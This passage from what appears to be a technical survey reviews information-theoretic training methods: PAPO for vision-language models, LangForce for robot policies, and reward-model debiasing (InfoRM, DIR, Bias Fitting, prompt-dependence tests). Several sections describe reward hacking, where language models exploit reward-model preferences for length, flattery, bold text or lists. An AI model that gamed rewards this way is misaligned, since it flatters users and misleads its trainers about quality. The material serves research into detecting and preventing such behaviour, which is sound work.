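On average, the last term equals the divergence that PAPO is supposed to reward. In the main 7B run, the reward was weighted 0.02 and the penalty 0.05, so with a correct KL estimate the two together would discourage the divergence. With the printed formula, the net effect depends on the ratio ρ. If a response is three times as likely with the real image as with the masked one, the penalty on ln ρ outweighs the reward, but if it is ten times as likely, the reward is larger. This may be why the masked penalty delayed the collapse without preventing it. It also makes the 7B result weaker evidence that rewarding the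 divergence improved accuracy.

One 7B run with weak entropy penalties collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4%, slightly above GRPO. Its counting accuracy was 92.5%, higher than in the stable runs, but its average on the other tests fell from 56.9% to 55.2%. An engineer who checked only a test that depends heavily on the image, such as counting, could have mistaken this run for the best one.

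### LangForce: instructions for robots

Lian and colleagues trained policies without instructions. These policies almost always succeeded on LIBERO-Object, mostly failed on LIBERO-Goal, and scored between these extremes on three other tests, including RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
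| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

LangForce is their attempt to make a policy use the instruction without collecting new data. It starts from a log ratio that Bayes' rule allows them to write in two ways:

ln [ π(o|d,r) / p(o|r) ] = ln [ p(d|o,r) / p(d|r) ].

Both sides average to I(O;D|R). The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the movement, and the right side measures how much the movement helps predict the instruction. Lian and colleagues chose the right side because the policy contains a language model, which can calculate the probability of a written instruction.

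The method adds 64 learned tokens, called queries, to the language model's input and passes only their internal states to the network that produces the movement. The language model processes its input from left to right, so the queries can use only what comes before them. One input order places the camera view first, then the queries, then the instruction, so the queries can use only the view. The other places the queries last, so they can use both the view and the instruction. The robot uses only the second order when it acts, so the method adds no computation after training.

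The full loss has three parts:

L = 0.7 L_move(view and instruction) + 0.3 L_move(view only) − 0.1 L_ratio,

L_ratio = ln p(d|r,t) − sg[ ln p(d|r) ].

L_move measures the error in the predicted movement, and t stands for the query states in the first order. The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which makes training treat a quantity as a constant. Without it, the model could raise the ratio by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the view, much as PAPO can raise its reward by making the masked prediction worse. A separate stop-gradient keeps the view-only movement loss from training the language model to use the visual shortcut.

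### What the ratio term rewards in practice

The implemented ratio does not measure what the derivation describes. In the first order, the queries come before the instruction, so their states t depend only on the camera view r. By the data processing inequality they cannot contain any information about the instruction that the view lacks:

I(T;D|R) = 0.

With ideal predictors, the two probabilities in L_ratio would be equal, so the term would be zero. Lian and colleagues argue that the queries represent the movement, but a movement predicted from the view alone is also a function of the view. To match the derivation, the language model would need to be given the demonstrated movement or the one the policy produces with the instruction, and the term includes neither.

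The stop-gradient also removes the comparison from training. It makes ln p(d|r) a constant with zero gradient, so subtracting it changes the reported ratio but not any training step. The remaining term trains the model to predict the instruction from the camera view through the queries, and being able to predict the instruction from the view is what lets a policy ignore its instruction in the first place. The term could still help a real network, because 64 extra tokens allow more computation and may make information about the scene easier to use, but this would not reward the model for following the instruction.

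Lian and colleagues nevertheless report that average success on four tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from their training data. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.2% |
| Original policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the view | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
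| Both input orders, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Both input orders and the ratio term, no view-only movement loss | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

More than half of the 11.3-point gain remained without the ratio term. This may be because the view-only loss gives the movement network extra practice at handling objects, which makes it easier to learn what the instruction changes. Forcing everything through a small number of queries may also help. Success rose from 49.7% with 16 queries to 57.5% with 64.

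The ratio term appears to add the other 5.2 points, but the size of this effect is uncertain. Doubling the term's weight gave 65.5%, and tripling it gave 61.6%, about the same as leaving it out. Lian and colleagues give one success rate for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs. They also report 63.5% for the full method in their discussion of these experiments, three points below the figure in their tables.

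If the effect is real, it may come from preserving the language model's abilities. After ordinary robot training, the original policy's language model answered text-only questions with gibberish, while LangForce's still answered coherently. Predicting the instruction through the queries may also push the queries' states toward features that language describes, such as which object is a carrot. The version trained to predict the instruction from the view was meant to rule out such explanations, but it lacked the queries and the two input orders. A better control would keep both and train the language model to predict the instruction without routing the prediction through the queries.

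They also tested how well each model could predict the instruction from the view on LIBERO-Goal. The average loss was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the original policy, which they interpret as LangForce preserving healthy uncertainty about the task. But a scene with ten possible instructions leaves at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of uncertainty about the whole instruction. Nearly all of the loss in both models is therefore prediction error, and LangForce's is larger. A worse prediction from the view also raises the measured ratio, even though the stop-gradient prevents training from directly worsening that prediction to raise the ratio.

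The real-robot experiments test instruction-following better than SimplerEnv does. SimplerEnv's four tasks use different objects, so a policy can improve by recognising or handling objects better, without having to choose between two requests in the same scene. For the real-robot tests, Lian and colleagues recorded demonstrations for four vegetables in one scene. LangForce then succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts to pick up a named vegetable, compared with 71 for the original policy. With a red block, whose colour was missing from the new demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the original policy. These results suggest that the whole method improved instruction-following, but they do not show which part was responsible.

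### How robots respond to changed instructions

*APT*, a June 2026 paper by another group, found that LangForce had become more sensitive to language, but with a trade-off. It compared LangForce with other policies on LIBERO-PRO, which either changes the object named in the instruction or swaps the positions of objects and leaves the instruction unchanged. The table averages the results over four sets of tasks. π0.5 is a widely used robot policy, and APT is the paper's own method, which trains the movement network on camera views before introducing language.

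| Policy | Different object named | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT | 28% | 27% |

The paper suggests that LangForce makes movements depend so strongly on language that the policy neglects visual cues. This is possible, but the ratio term as implemented does not directly reward such dependence, and the policies also differ in their architecture and earlier training. A single success rate is still not enough to compare the policies, because LangForce and π0.5 had similar averages over both kinds of change (14% and 11%) but failed in nearly opposite ways.

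Sensitivity to language can also hurt performance on tasks that do not require it. When Dong and colleagues ran their translation test on π0.5, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.6% to between 11% and 17%, close to the score of Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions. On LIBERO-Object, success fell from 98.8% to between 68% and 81%, even though the policy without instructions almost never failed there. The unfamiliar words disrupted movements that the camera view alone could have determined.

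Dong and colleagues also compared how strongly small changes to the instruction and to the image would alter each movement, and found that the instruction's influence was concentrated in a minority of steps. Adjusting the model's internal representation only at those steps made the model more robust to translation. PAPO applies its reward equally to every token of a response, including those that have nothing to do with the image. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the tokens more selectively in future work.

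A robot model's movements may depend on words other than those that identify the task. In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and measured the effect inside the networks that produce movements. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction such as "left" had some of the largest effects. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene had about as little effect as replacing it with a synonym. A regularizer that rewards overall dependence on the instruction would reward such a model for responding to "left" and "right", even if it ignored the name of the object to pick up.

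## Reward models: removing length, flattery and formatting

Developers use reward models to train language models where no program can check the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))).

A 1-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a 2-point lead means 88%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability for the chosen response, which is the ranking loss used earlier for the batch of four pairs.

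The ranking loss rewards any feature that predicts the choice. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used test data in which the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. Knowing only which response is longer gives about 0.02 bits of information about the choice. Yet their ordinary reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter.

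A reward model can learn a bias towards formatting from very few examples. Li and colleagues added pairs to a training set in which the two responses had the same content, and falsely labelled the formatted one as better. In 0.7% of the training pairs the favoured response was in bold, and in 1.4% it was a list. An ordinary reward model then gave the higher score to bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and to lists in 92.5%.

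Later training amplifies such preferences. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting from its starting point π₀. If the penalty has weight κ, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(response | prompt) × e^(r/κ).

With κ = 0.02, a 0.1-point bonus for padding multiplies the probability of a padded response, relative to an equally good concise one, by 148. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without an improvement in quality.

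### InfoRM: a bottleneck on the whole representation

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove irrelevant features without listing them. It places a variational information bottleneck between the language model and the score, so a small second network computes the score from the noisy representation T. The bottleneck's KL penalty applies to both responses in each pair.

X is the prompt and response together, and the stated aim is to keep I(T;Y) high and I(X;T|Y) low, so that T retains only what bears on the preference. The KL term limits all of I(X;T), including the useful part, but limiting the useful part makes little difference because a preference between two responses carries at most 1 bit. The larger problem is that length takes few bits to encode, so a penalty on everything T retains may remove subtle signs of quality before it removes length, as with the white patch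 on the digits. Li and colleagues similarly object that InfoRM puts no explicit constraint on the biased attribute.

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. This model labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models, and in one version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. When they trained a language model against an ordinary small reward model, the scores from the small model kept rising, but those from the larger one eventually fell. When they used InfoRM instead, both sets of scores kept rising.

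They also noticed that hacked responses lay far from the others in InfoRM's representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(t) = √( (t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ) ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of T over the starting model's responses. In one dimension this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Their warning signal is the share of responses so distant that, if T were Gaussian, only 1% of the starting model's responses would lie as far out. They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward, which discourages the language model from producing outliers.

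GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. These responses were consistently outliers for four language models and in further tests on 15 datasets. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. The distance measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it cannot reveal a bias that the starting model's responses already have, and it could flag an unusually good response.

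On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's results to those of an ordinary reward model with the drift penalty in 62–71% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary model's results in at most 15%. The table gives the win and loss percentages on harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties.

| Language model | InfoRM against ordinary, no drift penalty | InfoRM against ordinary, with drift penalty | InfoRM and outlier penalty against ordinary, with drift penalty |
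|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2 to 6.5 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 to 9.5 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 to 5.9 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |

The large wins in the first column are against models with no protection from drift. Against models trained with the usual penalty, the bottleneck alone was slightly better in two cases and slightly worse in the other two, and only adding the outlier penalty gave it a consistent lead. GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, and these comparisons did not correct for length. On accuracy, which avoids that problem, InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and changed little on held-out pairs from its own training sources.

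### DIR: a penalty on a named bias

Li and colleagues call their method DIR, and it targets one attribute at a time. In essence, it maximizes

I(T;Y) − β I(T;B).

Minimizing the ordinary ranking loss maximizes a lower bound on the first term, I(T;Y). If the two responses come in random order, the preference has 1 bit of entropy, so the Barber–Agakov bound is 1 bit minus the ranking loss. In the batch of four, the loss was 0.45 bits, so T held at least 0.55 bits of information about the preference.

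In the second term, B records only which response is longer, because Li and colleagues found it too hard to predict a response's exact number of tokens from its hidden state. The rest works as in the batch of four, except that T is a difference between whole hidden states from the network's last layer instead of a single number. Training alternates between updating a two-layer critic and updating the reward model. CLUB estimates I(T;B), but the estimate is an upper bound only if the critic is accurate enough.

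The score is computed from the hidden state, so by the data processing inequality, a limit on I(T;B) also limits how much information the score difference can carry about length. Using the difference of hidden states, instead of both states side by side, raised accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 78.9% to 83.6%. Training with the whole procedure took about a third longer than training with the ranking loss alone.

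DIR subtracts in the order "chosen minus rejected", which fixes the preference label. The penalty therefore behaves like I(T;B|Y), not like I(T;B) for pairs in random order, though the paper does not discuss this. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 90% of pairs, and a perfect reward model always scores it 2 points higher. This difference is the same whichever response is longer, so it is independent of B. DIR therefore need not sacrifice accuracy merely because length and preference are correlated, as a penalty on unconditional dependence would.

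### What DIR changed

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR. This was the lowest correlation of any method compared, but length still accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. Li and colleagues do not report whether a new classifier could predict from T which response was longer.

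They then used each reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second column shows the trained model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The third shows its win rate against a GPT-4 model, statistically corrected for length.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | not given |
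| Ordinary, from the Skywork family | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 61.4% | not given |
| ALBM, a correlation penalty | 63.9% | 10.6% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 11.0% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 19.7% |

Three of the nine benchmarks account for 88% of DIR's 2.9-point lead over the ordinary reward model. About three-quarters of DIR's gain over the starting model comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the jump probably reflects a change in how it answers. The win rate is better evidence that people would notice an improvement, although a language model judged the answers. DIR's answers were also shorter, at 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline.

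DIR's results depend heavily on the weight β. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one, and its easy comparisons do the reverse. With β = 1, DIR scored 47.9% on the hard comparisons and 88.9% on the easy ones. With β = 10, it scored 64.4% and 74.9%, so style affected the model's judgments much less. But its accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply, and Li and colleagues chose β = 1 for their main experiments. That choice partly explains the modest fall in the length correlation.

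Formatting was easier to remove. The ideal is known in this case, since a reward model should prefer bold text or a list to the same content in plain text 50% of the time.

| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Accuracy in four RewardBench categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3, 71.4, 83.1, 85.1 |
| Ordinary, biased examples removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2, 64.4, 75.5, 81.4 |
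| Correlation penalty | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2, 72.8, 82.9, 89.7 |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0, 80.1, 89.6, 92.2 |

DIR lost 5.3 points in the category where ordinary training scored 98.3%, but gained 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three. The correlation penalty removed the formatting preference just as well as DIR did, so this experiment provides no evidence that mutual information is needed to remove it.

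### The flattery test

To test for flattery, Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses. In the most heavily contaminated data, 80% of the examples contained the sentence, and it was in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added it to the rejected responses in a test set. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, InfoRM's from 86.4% to 84.0%, and DIR's from 87.2% to 86.2%. InfoRM therefore removed much of the effect although its training did not specify this bias, and with lighter contamination it sometimes did better than DIR.

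Penalizing length and flattery together corrected each bias less than penalizing it alone. With 40% of the examples contaminated, accuracy on the flattery test was 82.6% for the ordinary reward model, 88.6% with the flattery penalty and 84.4% with both penalties. The length correlation was 0.481 for the ordinary model, 0.424 with the length penalty and 0.445 with both. Total accuracy on RM-Bench was still highest with both penalties, at 70.0% compared with 67.3% for ordinary training.

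A fixed sentence is much easier to detect than real flattery, which may consist of agreeing with a user's mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24–63% of cases. The researchers tried removing the direction in the hidden state that best separated agreement from disagreement. This could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. The same operation worked for length and for expressions of uncertainty. A more powerful critic might separate the two kinds of agreement, but DIR's flattery test does not show that it can, because the planted sentence in that test did not depend on whether the user was right.

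### Correlation penalties and Bias Fitting

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. *ODIN* (2024) instead trains two scores on the same representation, one correlated with length and one uncorrelated with it, and discards the first before training the language model. Both methods treat the effect of length as linear. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

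Zhao and colleagues (ACL 2026) account for a curved relationship between length and reward without using mutual information. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network then learns to predict the reward from length alone, by maximizing the correlation between its prediction and the actual reward. Next, the reward model learns to keep its score uncorrelated with that prediction while still ranking pairs correctly. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped slightly, so a straight line would have described it poorly.

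The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B. For the last column, they relabeled 8,000 pairs with each reward model, trained a language model on the relabeled pairs, and measured its length-controlled win rate against the same language model before this training.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% |
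| Fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| Bias Fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% |

Bias Fitting reduced the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the other group's method, and they used different models and data, so these figures don't show which method works better.

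Penalties differ in which patterns they can detect in principle. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to responses of 150 tokens and equally low scores to those of 50 and 250. If the lengths are balanced, the correlation between score and length is zero. The score difference also can't be used to predict which response is longer, because the favoured response is longer half the time. A curve fitted to score as a function of length would show the pattern.

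Now suppose every short response scores 0, while half of the long ones score +1 and half −1, for reasons unrelated to quality. The average score is the same at both lengths, so even a curve fitted to score against length would be flat. But if a developer generates eight responses, half of them long on average, and keeps the one with the highest score, that response will be long 90% of the time.

| Pattern in the scores | Correlation | Fitted curve | DIR's "which is longer" label | Mutual information with exact length |
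|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer scores higher | detects | detects | detects | detects |
| Medium length scores highest | misses | detects | misses | detects |
| Longer scores vary more | misses | misses | misses | detects |

Mutual information has an advantage over correlation, but DIR loses much of it by reducing length to a yes-or-no label. Its critic takes the full hidden state as input, which may contain more information than the score, and this could recover some of the loss. Labeling length difference in several bands would be another way to recover it.

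Mutual information measures how strongly reward depends on length, regardless of whether longer answers score higher or lower. This is useful because newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 or 480 words. Several recent reward models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, chose the correct answer less often when it was long. A fixed penalty per token would worsen this bias, whereas a penalty on the dependence between reward and length should reduce it.

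In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) change the training data instead. They generate pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. Training the reward model on these pairs with an ordinary ranking loss encourages it to score responses by their content. They report less length bias and more concise outputs.

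### Biases that nobody has named

DIR, the correlation penalties and Kim and colleagues' data all require engineers to identify the bias first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) has the same requirement. It corrects an already trained reward model for five features of style, each with its own measurement. InfoRM doesn't require engineers to identify the bias, but it also doesn't guarantee that any particular bias is removed.

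Removing one bias can strengthen another that nobody is monitoring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with an increasing penalty per token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. One likely reason is that hedges add length and reward models tend to penalize them, so a model trained to be brief drops them first.

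Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on the responses the language model learns to produce, which the fixed set may not contain. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They propose using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select responses, then measuring true quality along with length, confidence and flattery. Li and colleagues do part of this by reporting the accuracy and response length of the trained language models, but they measure flattery only in the reward model and do not measure confidence.

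The same work casts doubt on the length correlation as a measure of success. During training, a language model gains only when a response outscores others to the same prompt, but a correlation over a whole benchmark mixes prompts that call for long answers with prompts that call for short ones. An earlier correction cut the average overall correlation in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, but within individual prompts, three of the five ended with a stronger correlation than before, in the opposite direction. DIR's fall from 0.533 to 0.468 appears to be in the overall correlation, so it may understate or overstate the effect on training.

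Naming a bias lets engineers inspect it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of scores on a written list of behaviours. The weight on flattery was positive, even though the guidelines behind the training preferences discouraged flattery. Because flattery was on the list, the researchers could see the error and reverse it, and the reward then became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

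### When length is merited

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Thorough explanations with evidence are longer than vague answers and often better, and some users ask for detail. Li and colleagues regard the original correlation of 0.533 as spurious, partly because the chosen responses in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. This difference makes a learned bias plausible but doesn't establish what the correlation on RM-Bench should be.

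DIR can penalize a reward model even when its scores are right. Suppose half of the chosen responses win because they contain more correct facts, which makes them longer, and half win because they leave out errors, which makes them shorter. A reward model could score every winner 2 points above the loser, so the gap would not depend on length. But if its hidden state represents facts and errors separately, the critic can predict which response is longer, and the penalty then pushes the model to blur the distinction between facts and errors, which it needs. This may be one reason accuracy on RewardBench fell at β = 10.

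Whether a longer response is better depends on the prompt. A request for a full explanation justifies 500 words, but a yes-or-no question rarely does. A label that records only which response is longer doesn't capture this difference. ALBM adjusts its correction to the prompt, but a reward model can make the distinction itself only if its score depends on the prompt, and penalties on length, flattery or formatting don't ensure that it does.

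## Reward models: making the score depend on the prompt

For a reward model, D is the prompt and R is the response. The same response should score well under one prompt and badly under another. Researchers have tested whether scores depend on the prompt by swapping or deleting it, and their results differ.

### What happens when the prompt changes

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two datasets it had been trained on. For each pair of responses, they measured the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. They then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, so on average the chosen response outscored the rejected one by about as much with a random prompt as with the original.

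In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models' scores for solutions to mathematics problems changed when the question was deleted or altered, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question changed the scores less than replacing it with another problem's question or changing its numbers, so these models do react to a question that conflicts with the solution. Deletion may remove little information, because a solution usually restates the numbers and the goal.

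They also had a reward model choose the best of several solutions from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Without a reward model, the language model averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems.

| Solutions to choose from | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

With 16 solutions, the gain fell only from 2.1 points to 1.7 when the reward model could not see the question. But the original gain was small, so this test could not have revealed a large loss.

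Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found much stronger dependence on the prompt when they scored each response under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. The experiment was part of their work on *Poolwise*, a protocol for testing how well reward models select good responses from a pool that covers many prompts. The table gives results for six reward models on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness. The last two columns show how steeply the score rises with the human rating among responses to the same prompt, in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating.

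| Reward model | Fall in score under a wrong prompt (standard deviations) | Own prompt scores highest | Slope, own prompt | Slope, wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.45 | 99% | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 3.05 | 98% | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.19 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 3.95 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM | 2.63 | 98% | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 3.57 | 99% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

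The drops in score are compatible with what Mao and colleagues found, because a drop shared by two responses doesn't change the gap between them. The slopes are a closer comparison, and they suggest the opposite. Under a wrong prompt, the preference for the more helpful response weakened in all six models and reversed in three. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the slope for Tulu 3 fell only from 0.30 to 0.23, while that of the Llama-based Skywork model fell from 0.46 to 0.06. How much of the preference remains after a change of prompt therefore varies widely between models and datasets. QRM-Llama3-8B was not one of the six models.

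The control replaced every response with a stock reply. The original prompt then scored highest 19–21% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. The drops therefore reflect a mismatch between prompt and response rather than a general preference for some prompts.

The result also depends on formatting. On HelpSteer2, removing the special marker that ends a response reduced the drop from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for the Qwen3-based Skywork model, and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. An engineer who left out the marker could conclude that these models hardly use the prompt.

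A reward model's scores can depend marginally on the prompt even if the model does not use it, as in the coin examples. On HelpSteer2, 34–64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, 44–59% still did. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so their scores cluster even when the model cannot see the prompt.

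### Why the preference loss allows this

In most preference data, two responses written for one prompt rarely appear together under another, so the pair identifies the prompt. H(D|R) is then close to zero, and a reward model loses very little by ignoring the prompt, as with the robot instructions. Mao and colleagues point out that the ranking loss falls whenever the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if the model ignores every prompt.

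The loss allows a reward model to neglect the prompt but does not force it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the same preference pairs with different losses. With the Bradley–Terry ranking loss, a wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.88 standard deviations in the smaller model and 2.00 in the larger. When the models were instead trained to predict each response's rating, the score fell by 2.51 and 2.75. Some of this difference came from other training settings, but with the same settings it was still 0.4 to 0.7. Even the models trained with the ranking loss scored a response highest with the right prompt more than 90% of the time, although the training data paired no response with a wrong prompt. This is probably because they started from language models that had already learned how answers relate to questions.

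### Splitting the score gap in two

Mao and colleagues try to measure how much of a preference comes from the responses alone. For a given pair of responses, let g(d) be the score gap under prompt d. They split it into

g(d) = u(d) + c,

where the prompt-free gap c is the same for every prompt and the prompt-related gap u(d) may vary. Any value of c satisfies this equation, so they need a rule for choosing one.

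They write σ(g) for the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a gap of g, and define four random labels, each equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise.

| Label | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|
| W, the model's preference | σ(g(d)) |
| W₀, its average preference | σ(g(d)), averaged over prompts |
| Z, the prompt-related preference | σ(u(d)) |
| Z₀, the prompt-free preference | σ(c) |

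They then impose two conditions:

I(Z;W₀) = 0,

I(Z₀;W₀) = I(Z₀;W).

The condition on Z keeps the model's average preference out of the prompt-related part, and the condition on Z₀ keeps information about particular prompts out of the prompt-free part. The condition on Z₀ holds automatically when c depends only on the responses.

A useless solution also satisfies both conditions. If u is plus infinity and c is minus infinity for every pair, then Z is always 1 and Z₀ is always 0. A constant has no mutual information with anything, so all three quantities are zero.

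To rule this out, Mao and colleagues maximize the entropy H(Z), which is zero for a constant and at most 1 bit. They prove that the maximum is reached if, for every pair of responses,

average over prompts of σ(g(d) − c) = ½.

The prompt-related part then favours neither response until the prompt is known. The information conditions alone also allow other solutions. Suppose two equally common pairs have the same average preference W₀, and Z averages 60% for one and 40% for the other. The entropy is still 1 bit and both conditions hold. Requiring Z to average 50% for each pair is a sensible additional choice.

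The average falls steadily as c rises, so a binary search can find c without training another network.

### One pair of responses under three prompts

Suppose response A explains in 300 words how vaccines work and response B does so in one sentence. A reward model gives these gaps in favour of A:

| Prompt | Gap g | Chance that A wins | Prompt-related gap u | Chance that A wins, from u alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
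| Explain in detail how vaccines work. | 4 | 98% | 1.27 | 78% |
| How do vaccines work? | 3 | 95% | 0.27 | 57% |
| Explain in one sentence how vaccines work. | 1 | 73% | −1.73 | 15% |

If the three prompts have equal weight and c must lie between −10 and 10, the search goes as follows.

1. At c = 0, the average chance that A wins is 89%, so c must be higher.
2. At c = 5, the average is 14%, so c must be lower.
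3. At c = 2.5, the average is 54%, so c must be higher.
4. At c = 3.75, the average is 31%, so c must be lower.
5. Further halving gives c ≈ 2.73, where the average is 50%.

The model scores the long response higher even when the user asks for one sentence. Without the prompt-free gap of 2.73, it would score the short one higher. For this pair, the prompt shares 0.09 bits of information with the model's preference, compared with 0.21 bits with the prompt-related preference. The first figure is lower because a strong general preference for the long response limits how much the prompt can change the outcome.

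The ordinary average of the gaps, 2.67, is close to c here. But if the first gap were 40 instead of 4, the ordinary average would rise to 14.7, while c would rise only to 3.35. Mao and colleagues avoid the ordinary average because a few extreme scores can dominate it.

The value of c also depends on each prompt's weight, which in principle is the probability that the two responses came from that prompt. Mao and colleagues calculate this probability when a language model wrote the responses and its parameters are available. But a long answer about vaccines is extremely unlikely under an unrelated prompt, so the original prompt would often get nearly all the weight. Then c is nearly equal to the whole gap, and u is close to zero. This is another consequence of H(D|R) being close to zero.

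For other datasets, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among random prompts. If the one-sentence request in the example had a weight of 90%, c would be 1.18 instead of 2.73. The "prompt-free" gap therefore depends on the weights as well as the reward model.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

The method adds no penalty to the loss. Mao and colleagues use c, calculated as chosen minus rejected, to decide which pairs the model trains on at each step:

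1. They calculate c for the sampled pairs with the current reward model.
2. They train on pairs whose c is below a threshold, using the ordinary ranking loss.
3. They return the other pairs to the dataset, where each has a limited number of further chances.
4. They divide the latest values of c into a low and a high cluster, and move the threshold towards the boundary between them.

In the vaccine example, if the request was for one sentence and a person chose B, then c is −2.73 and the model trains on the pair. If the request was for detail and the person chose A, then c is +2.73 and the model is likely to skip the pair. Widening the gap between A and B in that case could strengthen the general preference for long answers.

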